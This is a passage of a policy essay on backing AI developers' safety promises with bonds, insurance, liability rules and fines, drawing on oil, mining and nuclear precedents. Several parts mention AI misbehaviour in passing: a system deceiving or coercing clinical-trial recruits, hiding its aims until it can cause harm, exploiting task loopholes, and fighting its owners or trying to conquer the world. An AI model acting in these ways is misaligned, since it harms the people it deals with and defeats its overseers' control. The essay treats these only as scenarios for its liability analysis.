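Companies with few assets usually met the requirement through a surety, which charged more to companies that were financially weak or had bad safety records. Boomhower explains that the effect on safety depends on whether the surety can observe how careful a company is. If it can, it can charge careful companies less, which gives every company a reason to improve. If it can't, the premium works like a tax that drives some companies out without making the rest more careful.

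Texas's bond requirement probably both improved drillers' practices and pushed weak companies out. The American Economic Association notes that better practices explain only part of the fall in violations, since many small drillers also produced less and those with the worst records left the market. A bond for AI developers that works by removing weak companies would do little to change the conduct of strong ones.

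Texas drillers are also tempted to break their promises at a different point than companies in an AI race would be. A driller usually abandons a well when the well is nearly worthless and the company is failing, whereas a frontier developer would be most tempted to take a shortcut when its next model looked most valuable and it had plenty of money. The Texas bonds dealt with the judgment-proof problem, in which a company ignores harm it could never pay for, but they did not have to outweigh a large gain from cheating.

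Some owners may defeat a bond's purpose by selling the asset it covers. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) finds that low-value wells are especially likely to be transferred to low-value companies. Transferred wells continue to produce similar amounts but are less likely to be plugged. A developer could similarly move a risky model to a thinly funded affiliate, so a bond agreement should keep the original developer responsible until the new owner posts its own bond.

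### The gap between bonds and clean-up costs

Drillers on federal land have posted bonds since the 1920s, but many of those bonds were far too small to cover cleanup. *Modernized Oil and Gas Bonding Protects American Taxpayers* (2026), a fact sheet from the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense, collects the official figures. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found an average bond of $2,122 per well. In 2023 the Bureau of Land Management, which leases the land, held about $425 million in bonds for 110,000 wells, or roughly $3,900 each. The Bureau put the average cost of plugging a well and restoring the site at $71,000.

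An owner that could escape its other liabilities through bankruptcy would save $71,000 by abandoning such a well and lose its $3,900 bond. A bond of that size would not deter the owner even if abandonment were always detected.

The minimum bond amounts dated from 1951 and 1960, and nobody had adjusted them for inflation. A company posted the same $25,000 bond for all its wells in a state whether it had ten or a hundred. The Bureau could demand more from a risky operator, but 82% of bonds stayed at the minimum. An AI law that sets a fixed sum and relies on officials to raise it later could have the same problem.

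In 2024 the Bureau raised the minimum bond from $10,000 to $150,000 for a single lease and from $25,000 to $500,000 for all of a company's wells in one state. Judging by the watchdog's figures, the new statewide minimum roughly covers the median operator, whose clean-up would cost $497,000. But the average clean-up cost per statewide bond is about $4.7 million, more than nine times the new minimum, because a few operators have very many wells.

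The increase may not last. In December 2025 the Bureau of Land Management issued *Federal Onshore Oil and Gas Statewide Bonds; Extension of Phase-In Deadline* (2025), which would give operators with existing statewide bonds until June 2027 to comply, a year longer than before, unless it drew significant objections. In June 2026 the Bureau's *Oil and Gas Leasing* (2026) proposed a return to the old minimums. Comments closed on 24 August, and no final rule appears to have followed by early December, so the higher amounts remained in force for new leases.

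The Bureau of Land Management argues that high bonds tie up capital and reduce drilling, and that it can use its periodic reviews to raise the bond of any operator that looks risky. It says it has tightened those reviews since the GAO's criticism. The SBA Office of Advocacy (2026), which represents small businesses within the federal government, reports that small operators had complained that the higher amounts created serious financial barriers and that the surety market did not remove them.

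Taxpayers for Common Sense warns that the change would leave the public exposed to $6.2 billion of clean-up costs, a worst-case figure that assumes every operator on federal land defaults. The Bureau estimates, as quoted in WORC's *BLM Oil and Gas Rule Revision*, that operators would save $7.4 million to $15.2 million a year and that the Bureau and the public would lose $1.3 million to $3.0 million, plus some harm it did not convert into dollars. Whether the lower bonds make sense depends heavily on the size of that unquantified harm and on how many more companies would leave without cleaning up once it was cheap to do so again. The Texas results suggest that many small operators could.

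State and federal policy are moving in opposite directions. In September 2026 the New Mexico State Land Office raised its minimum bond to $150,000, with more required from companies that have a record of violations. KANW's *New Mexico State Land Office finalizes increased bonding requirements* (2026) reports that the old bonds of $10,000 to $25,000 could cover hundreds of wells. Plugging just one abandoned well tends to cost at least $100,000. Industry groups say the office lacks the authority to raise the amounts, and the office has asked a court to confirm that it has that authority.

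Davis and Yang (2021), in *Why don’t environmental bonds fully cover reclamation costs?*, show that a government seeking to maximise its revenue may reasonably require bonds that cover less than the full cost of restoring the land. Companies that must post large bonds will presumably pay less for the right to drill, or go elsewhere. A government that wants AI companies to build data centres and pay taxes on its territory would have much the same reason to set bonds too low.

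### Coal mines

American coal mining has a more careful system. The Surface Mining Control and Reclamation Act of 1977 requires bonds that cover the estimated cost of reclamation, or restoring the land, according to FindLaw's *Mining and the Vanishing Surety Bond Market*. The regulator estimates what it would have to pay to finish the work itself if the company disappeared.

The company gets its money back in stages. The regulator can release up to 60% of the bond once the company has filled the pit, reshaped the land and controlled the drainage. It can release more when plants are growing again, but it keeps the rest for at least five years in wetter regions and ten in drier ones, in case the plants die. The amount held therefore falls roughly in line with the work left to do, which is necessary for a staged release to be safe.

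*The law and economics of reclamation bonds* (Gerard, 2000) observed that governments were making reclamation bonds standard even though few researchers had explained their rationale and fewer still had tested whether they worked. In Gerard's analysis, the bonds rely on reputation as well as on the sum at risk. A mining company that abandons one site will struggle to find a firm to guarantee its next bond, so even a bond smaller than the clean-up cost may be enough to make the company clean up if it has future projects to protect. Reputation doesn't provide this incentive when a company is closing its last mine. It would provide one for an AI developer that needed a new bond for every release, unless the developer expected a single release to decide the race between developers.

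Gerard also saw bonds as a way to move some of the risk of bankruptcy from the public to private firms. *Optimal environmental policy design for mine rehabilitation* (2012) lists other advantages that economists have claimed. Regulators may be able to inspect less often, and the burden of proof shifts from the regulator to the company, which has to show that it complied before it gets its money back.

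The system depends on willing sureties. The Congressional Budget Office's *Bonding for Reclaiming Federal Lands* (2003) reported that the supply of reclamation bonds had shrunk in the preceding years. After a serious accident anywhere in the AI industry, sureties might refuse to renew even a careful developer's bond.

Federal law also lets states accept a large coal company's own promise to pay, without a surety or collateral, if the company passes certain financial tests. This is called self-bonding, though it is hardly a bond as defined here, because the company gives up nothing in advance.

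The weakness became obvious when demand for coal fell. Alpha Natural Resources filed for bankruptcy in August 2015, Arch Coal in January 2016 and Peabody Energy in April 2016. Wyoming had accepted about $411 million of self-bonds from Alpha and about $486 million from Arch. In the bankruptcy cases, it settled for priority claims of up to $61 million and $75 million, about 15% of each company's self-bonds.

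The companies kept operating, so Wyoming did not have to clean up the mines at once. As the companies came out of bankruptcy, they or their successors replaced the self-bonds with surety bonds. But for some months the state had real security for only a small part of the cleanup, and it might have lost hundreds of millions of dollars if the mines had closed. In 2018 the GAO recommended that Congress consider ending self-bonding.

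The financial tests failed because they measured the companies' health in good times, and all the companies depended on the price of coal. Anthropic would likewise pass a regulator's net-worth test today, but its share price could collapse after an accident.

### A bond for the worst plausible harm

Engineers can estimate the cost of the work that well and mine bonds cover, but in 1990 the ecological economists Robert Costanza and Charles Perrings proposed a bond for activities whose harm nobody can estimate reliably. Before starting, a company would deposit the best current estimate of the largest damage the activity might do. The money would earn interest in escrow. If the company could later show that the worst case had not happened or was less bad than feared, it would get back the difference. If damage occurred, the authorities would use the deposit to repair it and possibly to compensate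 victims.

Suppose a regulator thinks a new chemical could do up to $500 million of damage, so the manufacturer deposits $500 million as a bond. Two years later, researchers show that the damage could not exceed $200 million, and the regulator returns $300 million. At a carrying cost of 6%, the refund saves the manufacturer $18 million a year. The bond therefore gives the manufacturer a reason to pay for research that it would otherwise be better off without.

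That feature is attractive for AI because an inconclusive result, like those of Anthropic's biology tests, would leave the developer's money locked up under an assurance bond, so the developer would want better tests. It would also prefer tests that were likely to give reassuring results, so someone else would have to choose the method and judge the results.

The main objection is the cost of insuring against an unlikely worst case. If the chemical has a 1% chance of doing $500 million of damage over its lifetime, the expected harm is $5 million. The deposit costs the manufacturer $30 million in the first year, so it might abandon a product whose benefits easily outweighed the risk. The objection is weaker, but still applies, in the cases Costanza and Perrings had in mind, where nobody knows whether the chance is 1% or 20%.

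*Limits to Environmental Bonds* (Shogren, Herriges and Govindasamy, 1993) also describes practical problems. Companies may not have the cash to post a bond. A regulator that holds the deposit may find reasons to keep it, which is the blackmail problem again. Legal limits on contracts can stop the parties from writing the terms they need.

No government appears to have adopted the scheme in full, though parts of it exist. Coal regulators can adjust a bond when the expected cost of reclamation changes, and New Mexico now asks for larger bonds from companies with bad records. But these bonds are based on the cost of a known task, so their designers did not have to estimate the cost of the worst possible outcome.

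### What people do in experiments

Researchers can see in the laboratory whether people post a pledge voluntarily and how others respond. Raub and Keren (1993), in *Hostages as a commitment device*, developed a game-theoretic model of pledges and tested it on some scenarios. Chris Snijders ran further experiments, some with Vincent Buskens.

Raub's main conclusion from this work is that people trust and cooperate much more when the pledge would compensate them for being cheated. Standard theory doesn't fully explain this. Suppose a player stands to lose $10 if her partner cheats, and the partner has pledged enough to make cheating unprofitable. She should expect him not to cheat, so if accidents are unlikely, she should trust him whether the forfeited pledge would go to her or be destroyed. In practice, people seem to care a great deal about whether they would get the money.

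This complicates the advice to send forfeited bonds to a third party to guard against blackmail. If executives react as the participants did, a rival might refuse to hold back its model in return for a $400 million bond payable to a public fund, but agree if it would receive even part of the money. A compromise would be to compensate the rival only for losses it could prove.

Raub also describes research suggesting that people respond to the gesture of posting a pledge as well as to the incentives it creates. The other player may see the pledge as kind and want to return the kindness, or feel insulted if someone who could have posted one did not. The player who posted it may also want to act consistently with it. Even a pledge too small to change anyone's incentives might therefore increase cooperation. An AI developer should not count on this with a rival whose lawyers and directors have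 weeks to study the numbers. A bond required by law would also lose much of the effect, because people are unlikely to see legal compliance as kindness.

Kopányi-Peuker, Offerman and Sloof (2017), in *Fostering Cooperation Through the Enhancement of Own Vulnerability*, let players in a prisoner's dilemma decide how badly the other player could punish them, in effect setting the size of their own bond. Participants learned to cooperate only when they had this option. Mutual cooperation was more common when players could raise their vulnerability step by step, and stop if the other did not follow, than when each chose a level once, without conditions. Those who wanted to cooperate also made themselves more vulnerable in the step-by-step version.

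This supports having both sides move chips into neutral territory gradually and at the same pace. It also shows that people will voluntarily put themselves at risk if they can watch what the other side does first.

Cherry and McEvoy (2013) tested refundable deposits like Gerber and Wichardt's in the laboratory and found that they could improve cooperation. But Gerber and Wichardt's scheme goes ahead only if every member pays the deposit. An experiment can show how members behave once they have all paid, but not whether the directors of five competing companies would all agree to pay.

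Laboratory games also leave out the hardest parts of a safety bond. The experimenter normally knows who cheated and takes the right person's money, so in the terms used earlier, d is 1 and f is 0. The players know what they could gain by cheating, and they can't go bankrupt or hire lawyers. Quek's participants only judged threats, so they were even further from real decisions. The results are useful evidence that people understand and respond to pledges, but they don't show how large a bond a regulator should ask for.

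### How far does the evidence carry over to AI?

The field evidence is strongest where an inspector can check the promised work. An inspector can see whether a driller has plugged its well, and a contractor can estimate what the job will cost. Similarly, an outside laboratory can say whether it has finished an agreed list of tests on an AI model. A forfeited bond could also pay for skipped tests, just as a well bond can pay for plugging a well. If a developer refused to complete $100 million of tests on an unreleased model, a forfeited $150 million bond could pay the laboratory to run them, provided the developer had to give it access to the model.

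The comparison with wells no longer holds once a model's weights are published, because nobody can recall them, whereas Texas can still plug a well its owner abandoned years ago. And if the promise is about results, for example that a model will give no substantial help to someone building a weapon, the adjudicator has no equivalent of inspecting the well.

The harm from a well also has a limit. Taxpayers for Common Sense reports GAO estimates that reclamation costs range from $3,069 to $603,000 per well, even with extreme cases included, so a regulator could require a bond that covers the worst of them. No one can give a comparable figure for a frontier model, so Costanza and Perrings's assurance bond would have to be either arbitrary or impossibly large. A bond against skipping a procedure avoids this problem because its size depends on what the developer would gain by skipping it.

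Frequency matters because regulators and sureties learn from repeated failures. Texas had thousands of producers, and they abandoned enough wells every month for a sharp drop to stand out. Suppose the AI industry had two serious violations of safety promises a year, and a bonding law cut that rate by 23%, as much as rule violations fell in Texas. If violations occurred independently and at a steady rate, researchers would need about 130 years of records before the law and another 130 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Sureties would also struggle to set premiums from so few violations. Minor breaches, such as late test reports, would probably be common enough to study, but a bond that prevents late reports might not prevent a secret training run.

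The biggest obstacle to applying the Texas results to AI is the number of companies. Boomhower counted almost 5,000 producers in the state in 2012, most with annual revenue below $2 million. The Hamilton Project (2023), a policy programme, argues that the threat of a lawsuit deters natural gas producers less than companies in many other industries, because most gas producers are small or medium-sized and bankruptcy limits what they can lose. Perhaps a dozen companies build frontier AI systems, and the largest are among the most valuable in the world. They look much more like the top fifth of Texas drillers, whose exits, output and water-protection violations barely changed.

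A bond could still affect them. The large drillers could already pay for nearly any damage they did, so the law gave them little new to lose. Even the richest AI developer, like a small driller, could not pay for the damage from a catastrophe. But to matter to a developer of that size, a bond would have to be far larger relative to the company than any that Texas required.

With only a few companies to oversee, a regulator could negotiate each bond separately, keep inspectors at every developer and notice at once if one tried to pass a model to an affiliate. But it would also find each company harder to punish. Texas could let hundreds of small drillers go out of business without much harm to its economy. When Alpha no longer qualified for self-bonding in 2015, Wyoming accepted 15% of the required amount rather than insist on full replacement bonds and risk stopping work at two large mines.

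## Which proposals for AI would put a developer's own assets at risk?

A Texas driller that abandons a well loses its own deposit or has to reimburse its surety. Under most financial proposals for AI, by contrast, investors, insurers, taxpayers or rival companies would bear much of the loss if something went wrong. The loss would affect the developer mainly through the price of its cover, so most of these schemes discourage shortcuts only if careless developers pay more for cover.

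The table compares the main proposals with the safety bond of the earlier sections.

| Arrangement | Whose money goes | What sets off the loss | Before or after harm? | Does the developer's conduct change what it pays? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety bond | The developer's | A broken promise | Can be before | Yes, it forfeits the bond |
| Catastrophe bond or AI risk bond | Investors' | A harmful event defined in the contract | After | Only through the yearly payment to investors |
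| Compulsory liability insurance | The insurer's | Legal liability for harm | After | Only if the insurer can observe it |
| Government indemnity | Taxpayers' | A disaster too large to insure | After, though the fee comes first | Only if the fee reflects it |
| Shared residual liability | The culprit's, then its rivals' | Damages the culprit can't pay | After | Partly, through a risk formula |
| Fine-insured bounty | The insurer's | A conviction | Can be before | Through the premium |
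| Near-miss damages | The developer's or its insurer's | A small harm that could have been a catastrophe | After the small harm, before the catastrophe | Yes, riskier systems mean larger damages |
| Windfall Clause | The most successful developer's | Extremely large profits | Regardless of harm | No |

### Catastrophe bonds and AI risk bonds

Insurers already use catastrophe bonds to pass on the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes, and AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes them for frontier AI. Investors rather than the developer put up the money, so these bonds have little in common with a safety bond.

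1. The developer issues the bond through a special-purpose vehicle, a separate legal entity that holds the money.
2. Investors buy the bond, and the vehicle keeps their money in safe assets as collateral.
3. The developer pays the investors a yearly coupon, which is much like an insurance premium.
4. If a catastrophe defined in the contract occurs, the vehicle pays out some or all of the collateral and the investors bear the loss. Otherwise they get their money back when the bond ends.

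AI Frontiers estimates that investors would lose 2% of their money a year on average. It expects them to demand 10% to 14% a year, which is that 2% plus four to six times that amount, because nobody can model the risk well. At 12%, a developer would pay $48 million a year for $400 million of cover. The investors would lose the $400 million after a catastrophe, whereas the developer would lose it with a safety bond of the same size.

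Any deterrence therefore has to come from the coupon. The AI Frontiers proposal would add a surcharge based on an independent index of each developer's safety practices. Suppose a careful developer pays 10% and a careless one 14%. On $400 million of cover, the careless developer would pay an extra $16 million a year. At that rate, the surcharges would take twelve and a half years to offset the $200 million gained from the shortcut in the earlier examples.

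If the developer is rich, even that overstates the gain in safety. Suppose skipping tests raises the yearly chance of a disaster from 1% to 5%. A developer that would have to pay the first $400 million of damages itself loses an extra $16 million a year on average by skipping the tests. Once investors cover those damages, the $16 million surcharge only restores the incentive that the cover removed. The surcharge creates a new incentive if the developer was too poor to pay the damages itself.

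The trigger for payment could be a court award, which is accurate but slow, or a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to resources above some limit. It could also be total losses across the industry, which avoids arguments about whose model was responsible but makes careful developers help pay for losses that careless ones cause. AI Frontiers suggests moving the money into escrow when a technical failure occurs and paying it out after a court confirms liability.

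Investors may not want these bonds, since an AI disaster would probably also hurt their technology shares. AI Frontiers argues that a failure to sell them would suggest that the risk is higher than developers or regulators assume. It might equally show that investors won't buy something they can't price.

A related design, the AI risk bond, covers harm from the unpredictable behaviour of today's systems, such as exploiting a loophole in a task or repeatedly giving confident but false answers. The cash flows are almost the same. Investors' money is held in escrow. If a payout event occurs, the money goes to the victims; otherwise, investors get it back with a return. The developer itself defines the payout event. Auditors rate how well the developer manages its risks, and investors use the ratings to decide what return to demand.

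In the model behind the proposal, investors lose everything if the system's impact falls to a trigger level τ or below. The chance of this is 1/(1 + e^((μ − τ)/s)), where μ is the expected impact and s measures investors' uncertainty about it. The table gives illustrative values. Its last column assumes that a safe asset pays 4% and that investors want only the same average return from the bond. The model's investors dislike risk, so they would demand a higher return.

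| Expected impact minus trigger (μ − τ) | Uncertainty (s) | Chance of a payout | Yield investors need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1.8% | 5.9% |
| 3 | 1 | 4.7% | 9.2% |
| 4 | 2 | 11.9% | 18.1% |

A developer can therefore reduce its yield by making its system safer or by disclosing enough to make it more predictable. On a $400 million bond, the difference between the top and bottom rows is about $49 million a year.

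The developer also chooses τ, and the proposal relies on investors to punish a developer that defines the payout event too narrowly. But investors lose money only when the event happens, so in the model a narrower definition makes the bond safer for them and lowers the yield. A vague definition might put them off, but a clear one that almost never applies should suit them. Auditors could mark such a bond down, though it would probably be simpler for a regulator to set the trigger.

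### Does compulsory insurance make companies safer?

The firm in the judgment-proof example skipped $100 million of tests because most of the damage it risked would fall on others. Suppose the law makes it insure against the full $10 billion of possible damage. If the insurer can verify the tests and charges only the expected damage, testing cuts the premium from $500 million to $100 million, which saves the firm $300 million after it pays for the tests. If the insurer can't tell whether the firm tested, the premium is the same either way, so the firm has no reason to test.

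Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff argued in Lawfare that liability insurers are unlikely to price AI cover in a way that encourages companies to reduce the risk. Trout (2026) replied in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*. He works for a company that insures AI risks, though he did the underlying research before he joined.

Trout finds that insurers can reduce harm where companies already had too little reason to be careful, though he accepts that insurance can also make companies careless, since someone else pays for their mistakes. A homeowner gets only part of the benefit of a fireproof house, because it also protects the neighbours, while an insurer that covers the whole street gets much more of it. Trout thinks AI developers are in the homeowner's position, since their rivals benefit from their safety research and one company's disaster would hurt the whole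 industry.

The evidence from cyber insurance is mixed. Insurers have begun to scan their customers' systems continuously instead of relying on yearly questionnaires, and they now require certain basic protections. But lawyers supplied by insurers have sometimes stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the customer, because the findings could have become evidence of negligence. This reduces the insurer's liability and makes the next incident more likely. Trout proposes that governments require disclosure and clarify who is liable.

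His best example for catastrophes is nuclear power. By the 1970s, with very little data, insurers estimated about one serious incident per 400 reactor-years, which turned out to be the right order of magnitude. The latest government report at the time put the rate at one per 20,000. This is good evidence that insurers can price a rare disaster when they know they are covering it, but weaker evidence that they can do so for AI, because this year's model may be dangerous in ways that last year's was not.

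Insurers are also reluctant to offer this cover. According to Trout, OpenAI and Anthropic already can't buy enough insurance for harms far smaller than those experts warn about. The 2017 NotPetya cyberattack cost roughly $10 billion worldwide, twenty times the largest initial pool that AI Frontiers expects from catastrophe bonds.

The biggest companies might respond by setting up a captive, a subsidiary that insures its own parent. A captive would put the developer's own money at risk, but no independent insurer would inspect the developer. Trout would prefer a mutual, a non-profit insurer that the developers own together. If they wouldn't form one, the government could require the insurance and make insurers provide it through a joint pool.

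Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, would require more insurance cover for models with more potentially dangerous capabilities. A developer that could neither persuade an insurer to cover it nor raise enough capital to insure itself would not be allowed to deploy the model. This resembles a bond in that the developer must show before release that the money is available. But a developer that skipped a promised test would lose none of that money unless harm followed.

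Schwarcz, Wolff and Trout agree that insurance won't govern AI well without help from public policy. They disagree mostly about how much insurers would respond to that help, and no record of AI claims is long enough to settle the question.

### The government as insurer

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes a compulsory government scheme for disasters that no insurer can cover. Developers would pay a fee for every training run above a threshold of effective compute (computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms). The government would estimate how bad each kind of disaster would be, and experts, including the developers, would estimate how likely it was in a regular survey.

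Developers know the most about their own systems, but they also want low fees. Trout would pay respondents using the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards answers that are more common than respondents predicted. Suppose 30% of respondents put the chance of some disaster above 1%, but respondents predicted, on average, that only 20% would. Those who gave that answer earn a bonus. If most of the others answer honestly, each respondent maximises their expected bonus by answering honestly too. The government could also ignore a developer's own answers when it sets that developer's fee, and make sure that most respondents are independent.

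The fees would help pay for safety research. Developers would choose which projects to support, and the government would add more money to projects with many backers. Under the usual matching formula, a project that receives $1 million from each of four developers ends up with a total of $16 million, while a project that receives $4 million from a single developer gets no government money.

Trout criticises the fees in the American nuclear scheme because they depended only on a plant's maximum power output, which gave operators no reason to take more care once they had chosen a design. His own fee could have a similar flaw. If it depends on effective compute, a careless developer pays as much as a careful one that trains a model of the same size, unless the survey also covers each developer's precautions. And once a developer has paid the fee for a training run, the fee doesn't deter it from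 skipping later tests.

### Making rivals pay

In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025), Ben Gil Friedman proposes that if a developer causes a catastrophe and can't pay all the damages, the other frontier companies must cover the remainder, with riskier companies paying larger shares. He borrows the idea from the American funds that pay policyholders when an insurance company fails.

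Suppose a developer causes a catastrophe that does $100 billion of damage, and it can pay only $40 billion. The other companies split the remaining $60 billion in proportion to their risk scores, so a rival with a third of their total score owes $20 billion. If skipping tests would raise the developer's chance of causing the catastrophe from 1% to 5%, it would add $800 million to the rival's expected costs. The rival therefore has a strong reason to watch the developer and might well insist on a safety bond.

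A developer might take more risks if its rivals would share the cost of any harm it caused. Friedman mainly proposes that rivals pay nothing until the culprit has run out of money. He is not sure this is right for AI, because a developer's failure could interrupt important safety work or let less scrupulous companies buy its assets. An alternative is to make rivals pay earlier but treat their contributions as loans that the culprit must repay.

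The proposal depends on rivals being able to see and stop a shortcut, but competitors usually hide their work from each other. Friedman's suggested antitrust exemption for safety agreements would help. The suggested risk formula is less helpful because it uses computing power, model size and revenue from AI products, so a developer would not reduce its share by testing more carefully.

### Insured fines and bounties

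Robin Hanson's *Privately Enforced & Punished Crime* proposes replacing most criminal punishment with fines. Everyone would have to carry enough insurance to pay the fines, and private bounty hunters would earn money by finding offenders and proving their guilt in court. Insurers could charge more to customers they found suspicious, or less to those who agreed to monitoring.

The blog post *fine insured bounties as ai deterrent* proposes using fines to reward people who report AI development, and calls the idea a "hare-brained scheme". In its example, Arkansas imposes a $1,000 fine on anyone who tries to advance AI and gives the money to whoever reported them, though the post would set a much higher fine in practice. A large research team would be hard to keep together, because any member could report all the others. The scheme is meant to stop AI development altogether, but a government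 could use the same method against developers that break safety promises.

Suppose the fine for skipping a promised test is $400 million, and a court convicts a cheating developer 60% of the time and an honest one 5% of the time. If an insurer covers the fine and can tell the two apart, it charges the honest developer $20 million and the cheating one $240 million. The $220 million difference is the same deterrent that a $400 million safety bond would create. If the insurer can't tell them apart, both pay the same premium and the insurance removes the deterrent. A surety bond avoids this because the developer has to repay the surety.

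Hanson points out that a large gap between the fine and the bounty can encourage hunters who want bounties, or governments that want fines, to create crimes. The Arkansas version also has a loophole, since an offender who turns himself in pays the fine to himself. The post even discusses luring developers into the state to collect the bounty, which shows how easily this system could become the kind of extortion that a bond agreement has to prevent.

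### Damages for near misses

Weil's answer to the judgment-proof problem is to make developers pay when a smaller accident reveals that they were risking a catastrophe.

Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial, can't find enough volunteers honestly, and deceives or pressures people into joining. A hundred of them suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in total. A jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe that would cause $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage from that risk is $2 billion, so each of the 100 victims would receive another $20 million in punitive damages.

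This proposal comes closest to taking the developer's own money before a catastrophe. However, the developer would pay because of an accident, not a broken promise, and nobody holds the money in advance. A developer with few assets could still fail to pay, so Weil combines the damages with compulsory insurance. An insurer that had to pay the $2 billion would have good reason to inspect the developer, but the deterrent would again depend on what the insurer could see.

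Weil's proposal would require American courts to change how they award punitive damages. They normally do so only for malice or recklessness, and they dislike awards that are many times the actual harm, while Weil's example uses a multiple of 200. Trout adds that courts would estimate the catastrophic risk erratically, and that a developer might find good lawyers a safer investment than better safeguards.

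Near misses must also be much more common than catastrophes. Weil explains in *Your AI Breaks It?* that if there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can deal with harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable sum. If a developer could insure at most $10 billion, the limit would be $10 trillion. With only ten near misses per catastrophe, it would fall to $100 billion. A developer might also find it cheaper to prevent small accidents than a catastrophe. A system that hid its aims until it could do serious damage would produce no near misses.

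In *Foom Liability*, Hanson proposes setting damages at (M + H) × F^N, which doesn't require a jury to estimate the chance of catastrophe. H is the harm to victims, M and F are values that lawmakers choose, and N is how many of eight warning signs contributed to the harm, such as the system improving itself, deceiving people or fighting its owners for control. With M and H both at $10 million and F at 3, two warning signs lead to damages of $180 million and five to almost $4.9 billion. The formula is easier to apply than Weil's, but M and F would be largely guesswork. A separate post, also titled *foom liability*, suggests a penalty of about $10 billion, give or take a factor of ten, when an AI system tries to conquer the world and fails without hurting anyone.

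### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (2019) proposes that AI companies commit in advance to donating a large part of any profits so extreme that only an economically transformative breakthrough could produce them. A company that earned such profits would owe the money however carefully it had behaved, so the clause isn't a bond. It affects safety by reducing how much a company gains from being first to make the breakthrough.

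*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) studied this effect in an existing model of an AI race. Each company has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a company down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the company with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.4, there is a 60% chance of a disaster that leaves every company with nothing.

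The winner's level of safety depends on its lead over the next company and on enmity, the model's term for how bad losing the race is compared with a disaster. When the companies know each other's capabilities, the winner's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. For example, if the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, safety is 0.4.

If the winner must donate half the prize, and the companies regard a donation as 40% as bad as a disaster, losing the race matters less because part of the prize goes to causes that the losers also value. Effective enmity falls to about 0.31 and safety rises to 0.64. If the winner must donate about 71%, safety reaches 1 and the risk of disaster disappears. The winner's expected payoff rises from 0.4 to about 0.71, even though it gives most of the prize away.

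Bova and colleagues find that companies often gain by signing the clause before they know who is ahead. Their standard case has two companies, an enmity of 0.5 and an average disaster risk of about 23% without a clause. Both companies would agree to donate the whole prize if they regarded donations as at most about 40% as bad as a disaster. With five companies, the race is more dangerous and that limit rises to about 67%. Like conditional bonds, the clause would take effect only if every company had signed.

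Bova and colleagues also conclude that companies would rarely want to withdraw after learning who was ahead, which seems too optimistic. In their model, a leader whose lead is at least as large as its enmity already chooses full safety, so the clause only costs it money. The formulas imply that this happens about 56% of the time in the standard case. The leader's withdrawal wouldn't cause a disaster in the model, but it would deprive everyone else of the donations. They also note that a company with such profits might have the power to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

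The clause could still help where a developer stands to gain more from breaking a safety promise than any bond it could afford, because promising to give most of that gain away reduces the temptation. It does nothing to deter a shortcut worth $200 million, because ordinary profits fall below the clause's threshold.

### What developers stand to lose under the law

Fines come closer than most of these proposals to making a developer pay for breaking a safety rule, because a regulator can impose them before anyone is hurt. The next table compares the $400 million bond with the maximum fines under three frontier-AI laws for a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion.

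| Law | Maximum fine | Compared with a $400m bond |
|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as enacted in 2025 | $1m per violation | 0.25% |
| New York's RAISE Act, in effect from January 2027 | $1m for a first violation, $3m for later ones | 0.25% or 0.75% |
| The EU's AI Act, for providers of general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or €15m if that is higher | $1.5bn, or 375% |

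None of these laws requires a developer to post a bond or prove that it could pay for a disaster. The developer in the table takes in $1 million, the amount of the Californian fine, about every ten and a half minutes, so the fine could hardly deter it from a valuable shortcut. A regulator would have to prove 400 separate violations to collect fines equal to the bond.

The European maximum would be a much stronger deterrent. If regulators always imposed it, and made the same mistakes as the adjudicator in the earlier examples, it would deter shortcuts worth up to $825 million. But 3% is a ceiling, and regulators may well impose less. They must also investigate, then collect the money from a company that can appeal. A start-up with almost no revenue might owe up to €15 million and be unable to pay.

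The FRONTIER Act and Connecticut's pilot scheme rely on outside auditors, an approach that can reduce what a developer has at risk. AI Frontiers notes that certification in Connecticut would help a company defend itself in court but wouldn't protect it completely. A certified developer may therefore expect to pay less if its model causes harm.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 adds no financial penalty. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a company that ignored it would risk its reputation but would not forfeit any money.

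The case for backing AI safety promises with money still rests on examples from other fields. AI Frontiers draws on hurricane insurance, Trout on nuclear power and Friedman on funds for failed insurers, and none of them cites a frontier developer that has posted a safety bond. Two developers could have signed a bond agreement privately, but it would reassure only the people who knew about it.
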